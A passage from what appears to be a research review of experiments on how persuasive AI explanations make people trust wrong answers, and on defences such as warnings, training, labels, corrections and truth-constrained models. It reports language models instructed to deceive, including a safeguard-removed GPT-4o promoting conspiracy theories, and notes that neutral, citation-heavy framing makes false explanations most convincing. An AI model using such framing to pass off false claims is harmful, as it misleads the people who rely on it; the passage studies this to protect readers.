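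The experiment also can't show how much the persuasive text contributed, because the gap is between wrong answers accompanied by persuasive text and right answers accompanied by benign text. No participant saw an answer without an explanation. Danry's experiment included that condition, and there the verdict alone accounted for most of the effect.

Participants also only rated their trust. They did not have to answer the questions, and trusting a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The paper's sample question is about trust in the explanation, not in the answer. Someone might find an argument well made and still want to check the answer before using it.

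### Which questions and framings misled people most

Trust depended heavily on the type of question.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
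| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On easy questions, people clearly trusted wrong answers less than right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (p = 0.009), and they also did so in medicine and business. The researchers suggest that facts and figures sound authoritative in those two fields, whereas readers can follow and test an argument in mathematics or law. That explanation fits politics and history less well, since those questions also depend on facts. People may have known more of the answers in those subjects.

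The researchers found that wrong answers were most persuasive when the explanation resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. People usually trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy, and in nearly every field they trusted citations and statistics more than a general rationale. This supports Warren's suspicion that people respond to how credible a source looks, and a deceptive explanation can cite impressive sources too.

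The researchers' ranking of framings gives stronger evidence for an effect of citations than for an effect of tone. The two most persuasive combinations both used citations or statistics with a neutral tone, but six of the ten most persuasive combinations and six of the ten least persuasive had a neutral tone. All ten of the least persuasive used equations or proofs, but so did five of the ten most persuasive. Equations appeared only in mathematics and logic questions, so those combinations averaged at most about 20 ratings of wrong answers each. With so few ratings, chance alone could put them at either end of the ranking.

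Repeated exposure to wrong answers made people only slightly more wary. Trust fell by an average of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over all 40, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Participants without the relevant knowledge had little chance to discover that so many were wrong.

### Whether knowledge, education and logic protect people

The two experiments suggest that general ability protects people less than being able to check the particular claim. In Fan, Zhang and Yuan's experiment, people with master's degrees and people with only a high-school education trusted wrong answers almost equally, at 4.38 and 4.37. The more educated group trusted right answers more, at 4.97 compared with 4.63, so the difference between their trust in right and wrong answers was larger, at 0.59 points compared with 0.26. Fan, Zhang and Yuan interpret this larger difference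 as better resistance to persuasive explanations, but the more educated group was no more suspicious of wrong answers, which fits Danry's finding that cognitive reflection offered no clear protection.

Age shows a similar pattern. People aged 18 to 24 distinguished least between right and wrong answers, but they trusted wrong answers less than people aged 55 to 64 (4.49 versus 4.75). Older people were therefore not simply more sceptical.

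The experiments' results on knowledge seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different things. Danry's participants rated how much they knew about a topic, and people who know a topic well may still not know whether a particular headline is true. The other experiment identified cases where people felt sure of a particular answer. Neither experiment independently tested what people knew. A better test would measure people's knowledge before they see the AI's text, then check whether it predicts which deceptive explanations they reject.

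Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid reasoning, and people's low trust in wrong answers to mathematics and logic questions is consistent with that advice. But training in logic alone would give readers no reason to reject a valid argument based on invented facts, so they would still need to check the facts.

### Warnings, training and corrections

Warnings are among the easiest protections to try. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants stated their political views and then talked to a chatbot instructed to change them. Before the chat, some read a short warning that language models may be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48%, with an uncertainty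 range of 37% to 60%.

The effect was modest in absolute terms. Without a warning, views moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced this movement by 2.1 points, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The two methods may weight topics differently, but both show that people who were warned still moved towards the chatbot's position. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning.

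General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning's effect was specific to persuasion. But people's stated trust doesn't show whether they would still accept good arguments. The topics were political questions without agreed right answers, and every chatbot was trying to persuade. The experiments therefore can't show whether a warning helps people reject only false explanations or makes them reject true ones too.

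A longer intervention raised the same problem. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 participants play a language model in training, in a tutorial that took about 15 minutes. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = 0.045).

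Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the training seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. Among people who did pay, those in the tutorial group gave more to charity and less to the malicious chatbot than those in the video group, but these subgroups were small and no real money changed hands. The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted, so teaching people about AI may work for reasons that literacy questionnaires don't measure.

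Labels look less promising, because earlier experiments cited in *Train Yourself as an LLM* found that marking messages as AI-generated or potentially biased did not reliably reduce their influence. Readers can learn from an authorship label where a message came from, but not whether its argument is misleading. Showing arguments for and against an answer, as Palod and colleagues did, might help more, but they did not test this on deliberately deceptive text. A deceiver who controls the display could also leave out the opposing case or make it weak.

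In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model could lie. In the first, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, not a significant difference in size. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Correcting a false belief afterwards can work well.

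In a second conversation, a model told people who had heard the case for the conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and refuted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the correction targeted the specific false claims people had just heard. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to discover the deception and then reach the people who believed it.

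Developers can also make models less effective at deceiving people. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracies, it raised belief in them by 11.9 points, almost as much as the version without safeguards. When Costello and colleagues instructed it to use only accurate information, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while its arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective. In its arguments for conspiracies, the share of claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The remaining increase in belief may have come partly from the remaining false claims and partly from selective use of true ones.

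A deceiver would not give a model that instruction, so the developer has to provide the protection. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for conspiracies. Refusals protect people only if deceivers can't bypass them or switch to a more compliant model. They also don't help readers recognise a false explanation that gets through.
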